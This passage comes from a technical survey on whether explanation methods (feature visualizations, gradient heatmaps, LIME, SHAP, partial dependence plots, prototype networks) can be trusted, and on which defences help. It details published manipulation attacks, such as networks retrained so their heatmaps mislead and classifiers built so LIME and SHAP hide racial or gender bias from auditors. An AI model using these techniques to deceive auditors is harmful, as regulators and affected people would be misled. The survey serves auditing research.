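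The slope limit alone doesn't rule out manipulation either, because a unit can stay within it and still treat photographs differently from the images in the visualization search. Suppose a feather unit and a donut unit both have a slope limit of 1 and activations from 0 to 10, and every photograph is more than 10 away from every image in the search. Changing every pixel value by seven brightness steps is enough to exceed that distance. A function that equals the feather unit on photographs and the donut unit on the search images then stays within the limit on those two sets, and one can always extend it to all other images without exceeding the limit. By Goujon's theorem, a network with the limit built in can come as close to this function as a developer likes. A close approximation might still have different gradients, so this doesn't prove that the usual search would end at a donut.

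A much stricter limit would help, but it would restrict what the network can do. Even the present limits reduce accuracy. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026, *LipNeXt*) trained slope-limited networks with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet. One version classified 57.0% of photographs correctly, and 41.2% were both classified correctly and guaranteed to keep the same answer under any change up to a distance of 36/255 (0.14). For another version, trained for a guarantee up to a distance of 1, the corresponding figures were 41.0% and 22.4%. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the experiments above classified 76.13% correctly.

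These drawbacks are shrinking. An earlier slope-limited network trained for a distance of 1 reached only 18.8% accuracy, with guarantees for 14.2% of photographs. Hu and colleagues raised the guaranteed share from 22.9% to 30.0% on 400 of the ImageNet classes by making the network four times as wide. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs from ten classes, their best network reached 92.7% accuracy, with guarantees for 81.7% of photographs up to a distance of 0.14.

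Many current models would need design changes to have such a limit. Transformers rely on attention layers, which use the input itself to determine the weights they apply to it. Brau and colleagues explain that the slope of a standard attention layer is therefore unbounded. Modified versions exist, but none has guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A regulator would also have to check the certificate itself. Brau and colleagues describe exploitable flaws in the code of one published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified a network as robust on 98.42% of test images of handwritten digits, although many of them had adversarial examples within the supposedly safe distance. More generally, a common way of measuring how much a layer can stretch its input approaches the true value from below, so stopping the calculation early makes the slope limit look smaller than it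 is. A developer could exploit this to mislead an auditor, so the auditor should use a method that approaches the value from above.

Slope limits may still improve explanations without guaranteeing them. Serrurier (2022) found in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* that heatmaps for slope-limited networks trained with a particular loss from optimal transport theory had less noise and agreed well with human explanations on ImageNet. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that almost all the explanation methods it tested gave more consistent results on slope-limited networks than on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. These results are encouraging for people who study networks they trust, but they don't show that such explanations are harder to manipulate.

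### Are more linear units easier to interpret?

Another possibility is to train networks to be more linear. The theory suggests that simpler functions should be easier to understand from their feature visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 for which an earlier study had measured how well people could use feature visualizations to tell strongly activating images from weakly activating ones.

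To measure a unit's linearity, the researchers started a visualization search from each of the 20 photographs that activated it most. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so the search keeps the same direction, while for a less linear unit the direction changes from step to step. They recorded the angle between successive gradients over 512 steps and averaged it over the 20 photographs.

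Units whose gradients turned less at the start of the search tended to be easier for people to interpret. The rank correlation between the angle and the human score was a moderate $-0.36$ ($p = 0.001$), and it weakened when the researchers included later steps. They also measured how far the whole path of the search was from a straight line between its first and last images, but this had no detectable correlation with the human scores (0.02, $p = 0.86$).

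Geirhos and colleagues call this evidence very preliminary, which seems right. The relationship was strongest in the first few steps, and the low $p$-value may partly result from testing many path lengths. The result is also only a correlation. Units that respond to simple patterns could have straighter searches and be easier for people to recognise, even if linearity itself makes no difference. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical networks, one with a penalty on changes in the gradient and one without. Geirhos and colleagues suggest enforcing linearity this way but haven't tried it.

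Even if it worked, it would only improve how well people do on typical units. It wouldn't provide a guarantee, since even a perfectly linear unit with many inputs has matching functions.

### Networks designed to be interpretable

Some networks are designed to make their decisions understandable without a separate explanation method. A *prototype-based network* compares parts of an image with stored examples from its training photographs, called prototypes, and adds up weighted similarity scores for each class. For example, a bird classifier's explanation might be that the wing in the image resembles the wing in a stored photograph of the same species.

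The user knows something useful about such a network, because its last step is a weighted sum of similarities. But an ordinary deep network computes those similarities, and the user knows much less about how it does so. It can compute a high similarity for two image patches that look different to a person, or a low one for two that look alike.

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took a recent prototype-based network for recognising bird species and replaced its prototypes with parts of car photographs. The manipulated network still classified about 85% of the birds correctly, but it explained its classification of one bird partly by the similarity between the bird's eye and a car headlight. Two of the three networks they tested lost only about two percentage points of accuracy, while the smallest lost more. In other experiments, they manipulated medical classifiers so that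 the explanation concealed why a prediction had changed.

Headlights are an implausible explanation for a bird, so users can easily notice this manipulation. Manipulation is more worrying when the prototypes look plausible. Baniecki and Biecek also used photographs of bird species that the network wasn't meant to recognise, and the same two networks again lost only about two points. A user who sees two similar wings will tend to assume that the network compared their shape, when it may have used the colour or something in the background. Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the network can be just as accurate with misleading prototypes.

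Baniecki and Biecek argue that *concept bottleneck models* resist this manipulation. These networks first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a wing, then use those predictions to determine the class. People have labelled the concepts in the training data, so a developer can't simply replace them with something unrelated. An auditor can also compare a predicted concept with the image. The researchers didn't attack such models in their experiments, and they expect that more sophisticated attacks could succeed. The labels can confirm that a concept unit behaves as intended only on the labelled images.

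Prototype explanations can also mislead without any manipulation. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) examines how much an explanation must include to prove the network's answer. The usual explanation shows a few of the most similar prototypes, but the remaining similarities could still change the result. A sufficient explanation has to list enough of the network's internal components to guarantee the same class whatever values the others take. Even with everything unnecessary removed, it can contain thousands of components for a single image, too many for a person to read. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends this approach to more kinds of prototype-based network and finds that some designs suit formal explanations better than others.

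## Can heatmaps and effect plots change while predictions stay the same?

Heatmaps and effect plots can change almost completely while a model's predictions stay the same, because they depend on how the model behaves beyond its predictions for natural inputs. A gradient heatmap depends on how the output would react to small changes in a photograph, and other methods feed the model inputs that never occur in practice. Researchers have exploited both facts to manipulate explanations. Several defences help, but each protects against only some of the possible changes.

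### Same predictions, different slopes

Suppose that a model has one input, and that the data contain only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Consider the functions

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = x - \frac{\sin(20\pi x)}{20\pi}.$$

The sine is zero at every value in the data, so the two functions make identical predictions there. Between those values, they never differ by more than 0.016. But the slope of $f_1$ is always 1, while the slope of $f_2$ is $1 - \cos(20\pi x)$, which is 0 at every value in the data. A gradient heatmap for $f_2$ at those values would make the input look irrelevant, although the predictions follow it exactly.

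With several inputs, the slopes can differ even if both functions are linear. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, $-1$ for women) and income. Gender has a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so anyone who sees the gradient can spot the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 40% of income. Since $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is therefore zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times it to the score without changing any decision.

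| Input | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Tax | 0 | $-1{,}000$ |

Gender now looks negligible beside the two financial inputs. The new weights accurately show how the score would change if income changed and tax didn't. But they mislead users who don't notice that the two financial effects almost cancel out for every real applicant.

Photographs leave much more room for this, because they consist of many numbers but vary in far fewer independent ways. Suppose natural images form a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$ dimensions. The classifier's outputs on this surface then determine its slope in $d$ directions and leave the other $D-d$ open. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier and any target heatmap, there is another classifier with the same outputs on the surface whose gradient heatmap has a mean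 squared error of at most $d/D$ from the target. They scale the scores to lie between $-0.5$ and 0.5, so each of the $d$ fixed directions adds at most 1 to the total squared error, and the open directions add nothing. If images made of 3,072 numbers varied in only 30 directions, the error would be less than 0.01.

The proof assumes that natural images form such a surface, and it doesn't show that anyone can train a network to behave this way.

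### Changing the photograph

The first attacks altered the photograph rather than the network. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network classified correctly and changed each pixel value by up to eight brightness steps. The predicted class never changed and the network's confidence hardly did, but the heatmaps highlighted different parts of the picture. In one example, the heatmap for "trailer truck" changed to mark a cloud above the truck as the most important region.

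The attack worked on all three kinds of heatmap tested. The first was the plain gradient. The second, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image to the photograph, and was the hardest to manipulate. The third, DeepLIFT, compares activations for the photograph with those for a reference image.

Some of this instability appears without an attacker. When the researchers randomly changed the pixels by the same eight steps, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This is a strict measure, though, since the heatmap's general shape stayed much the same under random noise, whereas the deliberate changes moved its centre.

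Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, also chose what the new heatmap would look like. For example, they could alter a photograph of a dog so that its heatmap matched that of a cat photograph. They attacked 100 photographs for each of six explanation methods, using barely visible changes. The network's classification stayed the same every time, and its outputs typically moved by about 0.001. The attack gave comparable results on three other networks.

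Ghorbani and colleagues point out that these attacks don't make the heatmap method wrong, since the gradient is correct both before and after the change. The network's sensitivity really does differ between two photographs that look identical. But a doctor who uses the heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy would choose a different place after the change.

### Curvature

A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so changing the input cannot change the gradient. The attacks therefore depend on the network's function being curved. The images that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who wants to keep the output fixed has to move along this surface, and the heatmap changes as the gradient changes direction.

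Curvature measures how quickly the perpendicular to a curve turns as you move along the curve. Moving 0.016 along the edge of a circle turns the perpendicular by about a hundredth of a degree if the radius is 100, but by about 90 degrees if the radius is 0.01.

Dombrowski and colleagues use this to limit how far a heatmap can change. Let $h$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, $p$ and $q$ two images on the surface, and $d(p,q)$ the distance between them along it. Then

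$$\|h(p) - h(q)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,q) \;\le\; \beta C\, d(p,q),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the area, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The number $\beta$ describes how sharply the network's units bend. Ordinary units set negative results to zero, which creates a kink with infinite curvature, so the theorem applies to networks that use the smoother function

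$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$$

instead. A large $\beta$ gives almost the same kink, and a small $\beta$ rounds it off. The distance along a crumpled surface can also be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two photographs that look identical may be far apart in the sense that matters here.

The number of inputs makes things worse, because many tiny changes add up. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with the function $S = g(w \cdot x)$. If every input changes by $\varepsilon$ in the least favourable direction, the gradient changes by a fraction

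$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}.$$

If the weight vector $w$ has length 1, the sum of its entries' absolute values, $\|w\|_1$, can be as large as $\sqrt{d}$, or 388 for a colour photograph of the usual size. This example explains the size of the effect but not why heatmaps move, because all the scores change by the same factor, which leaves the pattern the same. A network needs more than one layer for the pattern to change.

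### Recent attacks on images

The early attacks relied on the network's gradients. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the model's predictions and heatmaps, and it changes the photograph in a single step. It takes a photograph from the class the model ranks as second most likely, finds the pixel values that matter most in it, and blends them faintly into the original.

How well this works depends on the network. With a 3% blend of the top 10% of these values, the scores from one explanation method changed by 71.9% on average for a vision transformer, compared with 31.5% for random noise. The model's confidence changed by about one percentage point. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the scores changed by 37.6%, hardly more than the 35.4% from noise. When the researchers blended in only the top 1% of values, noise changed its scores more. The percentages are based on the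 total change across all the scores, so they don't show whether a person would look at a different part of the picture.

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026), Babadi and Karimipour attack CLIP, whose heatmaps show how closely each patch of an image matches a description. In one example, the answer remained "bench" while the heatmap shifted to the background. Across three versions of CLIP and three datasets, the reported changes in probability were at most 0.004. The overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, where 1 would mean no change. Roughly 62% to 93% of the top patches therefore stayed the same, so the attack shifted the heatmaps but was far from controlling them completely.

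This attack uses gradients, but images prepared for one version of CLIP also changed the heatmaps of the others, with overlaps between 0.59 and 0.86. An attacker might therefore prepare an image on a public model and use it against a similar model whose weights are secret.

### Changing the model

An auditor can rule out altered inputs by choosing the photographs, but the developer may have altered the model. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained three ImageNet classifiers so that their heatmaps highlighted the edge of the picture, avoided the pixels that had mattered most, or moved away from their original centre. They targeted Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from a late layer, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes scores backwards through the network. On 10,000 photographs, more than half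 of the heatmaps met the researchers' criteria in 17 of 18 combinations of network, method and goal.

They also tried to swap the explanations for two classes in pictures containing both an elephant and a fire engine. This worked for about 95% of test pictures when they targeted LRP in VGG19, but for at most 4% in DenseNet121 with either method. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points across all the experiments.

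Heo and colleagues tested whether manipulated DenseNet121 networks had begun to use other parts of the picture, which would make the new heatmaps correct. They disturbed pixels in the order of importance given by each heatmap and measured the effect on the prediction. Disturbing the pixels highlighted in the old heatmap affected the manipulated network's predictions about as much as the original's. Disturbing those highlighted in the new heatmap had less effect than disturbing pixels chosen at random. The manipulated network therefore still used much the same parts of the picture, and the new heatmap was false.

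Anders and colleagues controlled heatmaps more closely, though on smaller images. They retrained classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects so that the heatmap for every image resembled the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and a single network could produce misleading heatmaps under three gradient-based methods at once. A developer with this much control could choose a pattern that looks more plausible as an explanation than "42".

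### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP don't use gradients. They explain one prediction by creating many altered versions of the input and observing how the model's output changes. Both then fit a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, to the outputs near the original input $x$ by minimising

$$\sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,[f(x') - g(x')]^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $\pi_x$ gives some altered inputs more weight than others, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. The coefficients of $g$ become the attributions. Anyone who can query the model can run this calculation. SHAP uses a weighting that makes the attributions satisfy certain rules from game theory.

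The altered inputs are often unlike any real ones. LIME can add random noise to each feature separately, and SHAP replaces some features with values from other records. An altered record might describe a 19-year-old with a 25-year criminal history. When Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) plotted real and altered records together in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, the two were easy to tell apart.

A developer can therefore use the same trick as in a fooling circuit. A detector sends real records to a biased classifier and altered records to a harmless one. Slack and colleagues built such models for data on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. Their biased classifiers used only race or gender. According to their summary, neither LIME nor SHAP marked the sensitive feature as important for any test record.

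The attack works because the explanation depends mostly on the model's outputs for inputs that would never occur in real cases. It doesn't require slopes.

### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot has the same weakness. It changes one input in every record and leaves the rest alone, so a curve for drivers' age can include predictions for 18-year-olds who have held a licence for 40 years.

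Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, show how a developer can use those predictions to obtain almost any curve. Suppose that at one point on the curve, a share $\lambda$ of the combinations is unnatural, that the model's average prediction for the others is $\rho$, and that it predicts $\gamma$ for all the unnatural ones. The plot shows

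$$(1-\lambda)\rho + \lambda\gamma.$$

If 60% of the combinations are unnatural and the average predicted claim for the natural ones is \$200, the developer can make the plot show \$150 by setting $\gamma$ to about \$117, without changing the predictions for real drivers.

The manipulation is harder if the inputs are nearly independent. If only 5% of the combinations were unnatural, the model would have to predict a claim of minus \$800 for them, and an auditor who looked at individual predictions would notice.

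Xin and colleagues tested the method on data about car insurance claims and criminal defendants, and made discriminatory models appear neutral while keeping almost all of the original predictions. Unlike an earlier attack, which altered the dataset used to draw the plot, theirs changes only the model, so an auditor can inspect the data and find nothing wrong. This matters in practice because the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in the United States expects insurers to supply plots of this general kind when they use tree-based models to set prices.

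### Smoothing

One defence is to average the gradient over a small area instead of measuring it at a single point. For $f_2$ above, the slope is 0 at every data value, but its average over any interval of length 0.1 is 1, the correct value. The average slope over an interval depends only on the function's values at the two ends, so small ripples can't affect it much.

SmoothGrad does this for images by averaging the heatmaps of noisy copies of the image, typically 10 to 50. Dombrowski and colleagues propose a faster method, which replaces the network's sharp units with softplus units when calculating the heatmap and needs only one forward and one backward pass. With $\beta$ near 1, this method largely restored the original heatmaps of manipulated photographs. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed heatmaps were also less successful, even though they changed the photographs as much or more.

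The predictions still come from the original network, so accuracy doesn't fall. But the heatmap now describes a smoother copy of the network, and more smoothing makes the copy less like the original.

Smoothing also makes it harder for a developer to produce misleading heatmaps by altering the model. To get convincing false SmoothGrad heatmaps, Heo and colleagues had to accept a loss of around 10% of VGG19's top-5 accuracy, compared with about 1% for the other methods. But smoothing doesn't help in the earlier bank example, because the bank's score is linear. The gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging it leaves gender looking just as unimportant.

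### Staying close to natural data

The bank's trick depends on a combination of income and tax that no applicant has. Anders and colleagues therefore keep only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which natural data vary. Since tax is always 40% of income, the two can only change together. Both versions of the bank's score now give 0.9 for gender, about 0.086 for income and 0.034 for tax. The discrimination is visible again, but users can no longer tell whether the bank used income or tax, because no real applicant's data could distinguish the two.

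In their experiments with images, the corrected heatmaps of original and manipulated networks looked alike, and direct attacks on the corrected heatmaps were much less successful. The main difficulty is finding the natural directions. For digits and clothing, the researchers could find them by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10, they had to train another network, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet.

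The guarantee also requires two models to agree on every possible natural input, not just those in a test set. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ agree only at the data values, and since they have a single input variable, there is no unnatural direction to remove. An auditor would need both this defence, which can't expose $f_2$, and smoothing, which can't expose the bank.

The corresponding defence for SHAP is to fill in missing features only with values that fit the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that this keeps the calculation on natural data but requires estimating how all the features depend on each other. For effect plots, the defence is to average only over records that have the plotted value, but Xin and colleagues warn that this mixes in the effects of related inputs. A curve for age might slope upwards only because older drivers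 have held a licence for longer, even if the model ignores age.

### Lower curvature and certified heatmaps

A more ambitious defence is to build networks whose slopes change more gradually. Limiting the slope itself isn't enough. The slope of $f_2$ never exceeds 2, yet it goes from 0 to 2 when the input moves by 0.05. Dombrowski and colleagues left changes to the training process for later research. Ghorbani and colleagues provide a little evidence about the effect on accuracy. They retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier with softplus units for a different measurement, and its accuracy stayed at 73%. The classifier is small and rather weak, and the comparison doesn't show whether its heatmaps became harder to manipulate.

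With a limit on curvature, one can certify a heatmap, that is, prove that it will change by no more than a stated amount if the input changes by less than a stated distance. Averaging over noise provides such a limit for any classifier. Let $F(x)$ be the average probability of a class over copies of $x$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every value. The second derivative of $F$ in any direction equals the average of the probability times $(z^2-1)/\sigma^2$, where $z$ is the noise in that direction divided by $\sigma$. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this average is largest if the probability is 1 wherever $|z| > 1$ and 0 elsewhere, which gives $0.484/\sigma^2$. The most negative value has the same size. Therefore

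$$\|\nabla F(x+\delta) - \nabla F(x)\| \;\le\; \frac{0.484\,\|\delta\|}{\sigma^2}.$$

A similar calculation shows that the gradient of $F$ is never longer than $0.4/\sigma$. If the photograph changes by more than about $0.82\sigma$, the certificate can't rule out that the heatmap disappears entirely. If the noise is a tenth of the brightness range, that limit is 0.08. Changing every value in a photograph by one brightness step is a distance of 1.5, and the certificate would cover that change only if the noise were nearly twice the whole brightness range. Real heatmaps may well be more stable than this worst case, but the certificate doesn't prove it. In practice there is also a small sampling error, because a computer can average only a limited number of noisy copies.

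Even a much stronger certificate would cover only changes to the input of one fixed model. It wouldn't prove that the heatmap fairly represents that model, or that the developer hadn't altered the model first. The gradient of the bank's manipulated score is the same for every applicant, so its explanation would receive a perfect certificate even though it makes gender look negligible.

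## What do attribution scores tell a user about the model?

Users often can't tell from attribution scores what would happen if an input changed, even when the scores are exact and nobody has manipulated the model. The most popular methods compare the model's output for one record with its output for others, then divide the difference among the inputs. A bank customer who sees a negative score for income can't conclude that a higher income would have helped, unless the model is simple.

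*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for SHAP and integrated gradients, no way of reading the scores is sure to beat random guessing on questions like this. The result holds even without the deliberate changes to heatmaps described above.

### Dividing up a prediction

Both methods need a *baseline*, which is one or more reference inputs for comparison. SHAP switches the inputs from their baseline values to the record's values one at a time and measures how the output changes at each step. The changes depend on the order, so it averages over all possible orders. With two inputs, let $v(S)$ be the average output when the inputs in $S$ have the record's values and the others have baseline values. The score for input 1 is then

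$$\Phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

Integrated gradients, introduced above, adds up the slopes on a straight line from a baseline $b$ to the record $x$:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + t(x-b)\big)\,dt.$$

If there are several reference inputs, one averages the results.

Both methods are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the record's output and the average baseline output:

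$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(B)].$$

They are also *linear*, meaning that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores. If a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.

### A score with the wrong sign

For a model with a single input, completeness alone determines the score. One example is $f(x) = x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline equally likely to be 0.8 or $-0.8$. The output at $x = 1$ is 0, and the baseline outputs, $-0.16$ and 1.44, average 0.64, so the score is $0 - 0.64 = -0.64$. But the slope at $x = 1$ is $+1$, so a slightly larger input would raise the output. A user who saw the negative score and reduced the input slightly to raise the output would lower it instead. This example is a small case of a result that Bilodeau and colleagues prove for polynomials.

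The score is a correct answer to a different question, since the output at $x = 1$ really is 0.64 below the baseline average. With another baseline, the same model has a different score for the same input:

| Baseline | Average baseline output | Score at $x = 1$ | Slope at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or $-0.8$ | 0.64 | $-0.64$ | $+1$ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $+1$ |
| 0.5 | $-0.25$ | $+0.25$ | $+1$ |

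Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to choices such as the baseline, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Knowing the baseline helps a user interpret the score, but it doesn't reveal the slope. The straight line $g(x) = 0.64(1 - x)$ also outputs 0 at $x = 1$ and has a score of $-0.64$ with the original baseline, and its slope is $-0.64$. So $f$ and $g$ have the same prediction, baseline and score at $x = 1$, but a small increase in $x$ moves their outputs in opposite directions.

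### Why no test is sure to work

Perhaps a user could learn to read the scores in a cleverer way. To rule this out, Bilodeau and colleagues consider every possible *test*, meaning any rule that turns the scores into a yes or no answer about the model's behaviour near the record. The question might be whether the output rises when an input rises slightly. Let $p_{\text{yes}}$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models for which the answer is yes, and $p_{\text{no}}$ the lowest among all models for which it is no. For any complete and linear method, and any sufficiently rich class of models,

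$$p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} \le 1.$$

Someone who ignores the scores and says yes 70% of the time already achieves $0.7 + 0.3 = 1$.

The proof works because a model's behaviour near the record can vary independently of its score. With the baseline of 0.8 or $-0.8$ again, suppose a function equals a constant $c$ up to $x = 0.8$ and $s(x-1)$ from $x = 0.9$ onwards, with a straight line connecting the two. Its slope at $x = 1$ is $s$. Its output there is 0 and its output at both baselines is $c$, so its score is $-c$. The constants $s$ and $c$ can each take any value, whatever the other is.

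Suppose two such functions have the same $c$, but one has $s = 1$ and the other has $s = -1$. A test receives the same score for both, so it returns "rising" with the same probability $p$. It is therefore correct with probability $p$ for the rising function and $1-p$ for the falling one, and these two probabilities add up to 1. For a model with many inputs, we can add together one function of this kind per input. Linearity and completeness then determine each input's score separately.

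The class of models only has to contain functions like these, and a network with a few hidden units can compute each of them. At least part of the baseline also has to lie outside the region the user is asking about. In response, *VARSHAP* (2025) proposes a score that depends more on the model's local behaviour and less on distant inputs.

Like the theorems about feature visualization, this result concerns the worst case, not the models that training usually produces.

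### Recourse and spurious features

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions from trained networks could help with two practical tasks. One was *recourse*, finding a change, such as a higher income, that would improve someone's result. The other was finding *spurious features*, which affect the model's output although they shouldn't.

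SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than random guessing on these tasks, so the failure also occurs outside functions built for a proof. But the result concerns particular questions, and the same scores might do better on others.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar problem inside a language model. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the activity in one layer into many features. SHAP's ranking of these features disagreed with the measured effects of changing them. Scores for a single input predicted the direction of an effect better than global scores did. They also predicted its importance better, but this advantage disappeared once the comparison controlled for which features were active. The scores were better evidence that a feature had an influence than that it had none, so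 they are weaker evidence for an auditor who wants to confirm that a model ignores something. The experiment covered only one model, one layer and one task.

### When users can rely on scores or slopes

The impossibility result has some useful exceptions. If the user knows that the model is linear, the score for an input with weight $w_j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{b}_j),$$

where $\bar{b}_j$ is the input's average baseline value. Suppose a loan model adds two points for every \$1,000 of income, and an applicant earns \$30,000 when the baseline average is \$50,000. The score for income is $-40$, although a higher income would help. A user who knows the baseline can divide $-40$ by $-20$ to recover the weight of 2. The sign of the score alone would have been misleading even here.

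Recovering the weights doesn't show which inputs are related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that many popular methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, give non-zero scores to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the outcome. For example, a blood test's result might depend on both a disease and the laboratory's temperature. A good linear model would subtract the effect of temperature, so temperature would get a non-zero weight although it has nothing to do with the disease. The score would describe the model correctly, but a doctor could easily conclude from it that temperature is related to the disease.

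The plain gradient is another exception. It isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and by definition it predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change. But it doesn't show how small the change must be. For $f(x) = x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, lowering the input by $h$ changes the output by $-h + h^2$. The gradient correctly predicts that the output falls when $h < 1$, but the output rises when $h > 1$.

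Often the simplest solution is to query the model directly. One more query at $x = 1.1$ returns 0.11, which shows that this increase raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues find that repeated queries can outperform many complicated attribution methods once the user has defined the question precisely.

### What does an explanation rule out?

A user who can't answer a particular question from a score might still learn something from it. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether a user learns anything new about the model's predictions from an explanation. They first posted the paper in 2025 and revised it in November 2026 with a new definition.

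Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of functions that the user considers possible. Once the user has seen the prediction for a record $x_0$, the remaining candidates are

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}.$$

The explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$ then reduces these to

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}.$$

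This second set contains $f$ and every function with the same prediction and explanation at $x_0$. Almost any explanation excludes some function, so Günther and colleagues require more than a smaller set. They draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ records and compare the combinations of predictions that the two sets allow on it. The explanation is *informative* if

$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0,$$

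where $|_S$ restricts the functions to the sample. In words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a combination of predictions that was possible before.

Suppose a model with one input predicts 5 at $x = 2$ and has a slope of 1 there. If the user knows that the model is a straight line, the slope settles everything, and the prediction at $x = 3$ must be 6. If the user knows only that the model stays within 0.01 of some straight line, the slope settles almost nothing. The function

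$$5 + 0.005\,\sin(200(x-2))$$

also predicts 5 at $x = 2$ with a slope of 1, but it never leaves the range from 4.995 to 5.005. One can add ripples like these to any line through the same point, so the prediction at $x = 3$ could still be almost anything.

Too much prior knowledge can also make an explanation uninformative. If users already know that the model is a straight line with a slope of 1, they learn nothing from seeing the gradient. A user also learns nothing from an explanation that only repeats the prediction, even though it is perfectly faithful to the model.

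### Complex functions

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. Given any finite sample, one can change the function in a tiny region around $x_0$ that contains no other records. This change can give the function any slope at $x_0$ without altering its predictions on the sample.

The same holds for all polynomials, and even for continuously differentiable functions with a known limit on their slope. The slope limit and the prediction at $x_0$ together restrict the predictions near $x_0$, but the gradient at $x_0$ doesn't restrict them any further, because the slope can still change arbitrarily quickly.

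SHAP depends on much more of the model than a gradient does, but it is still uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. It uses only the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with $x_0$. If all the inputs are continuous, a random record almost never shares an exact value with $x_0$. Because a decision tree sorts records by thresholds, one can be built that isolates each sampled record in a tiny region, gives it any prediction, and adjusts the outputs elsewhere to restore the average.

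The proof needs some adaptation for real tables, in which many people share the same gender or the same age in years. This seems possible when other inputs are continuous, because the tree can still make its adjustments on those inputs. It may not work for a model whose inputs all have only a few possible values, since a modest sample can cover every possible record.

Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, since a complex enough function can match each one by changing a tiny part of its behaviour. An auditor with SHAP scores for 10,000 records still couldn't strictly rule out any combination of predictions on new records.

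An explanation can fail this demanding standard and still be useful. Suppose a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, its output for one person is 0.9, and the SHAP scores add up to 0.6. The average output for the population must then be 0.3. If 1,000 new people are drawn at random, their average output will be within 0.05 of 0.3 with a probability above 98%. The user has learned something, although every combination of 1,000 predictions remains possible in principle. Günther and colleagues accept that conclusions of this kind fall outside their framework and leave them for later research.

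These negative results therefore apply most clearly to individual cases. A rejected applicant cannot use an average of 0.3 to predict with certainty what would happen to a similar person with a higher income.

### Simpler functions

The same explanations become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough. For gradients, the user needs a limit on how fast the slope can change as well as on the slope itself. If the slope of a function with one input changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, then

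$$\big|f(x_0+h) - f(x_0) - h f'(x_0)\big| \le \frac{\beta}{2}h^2.$$

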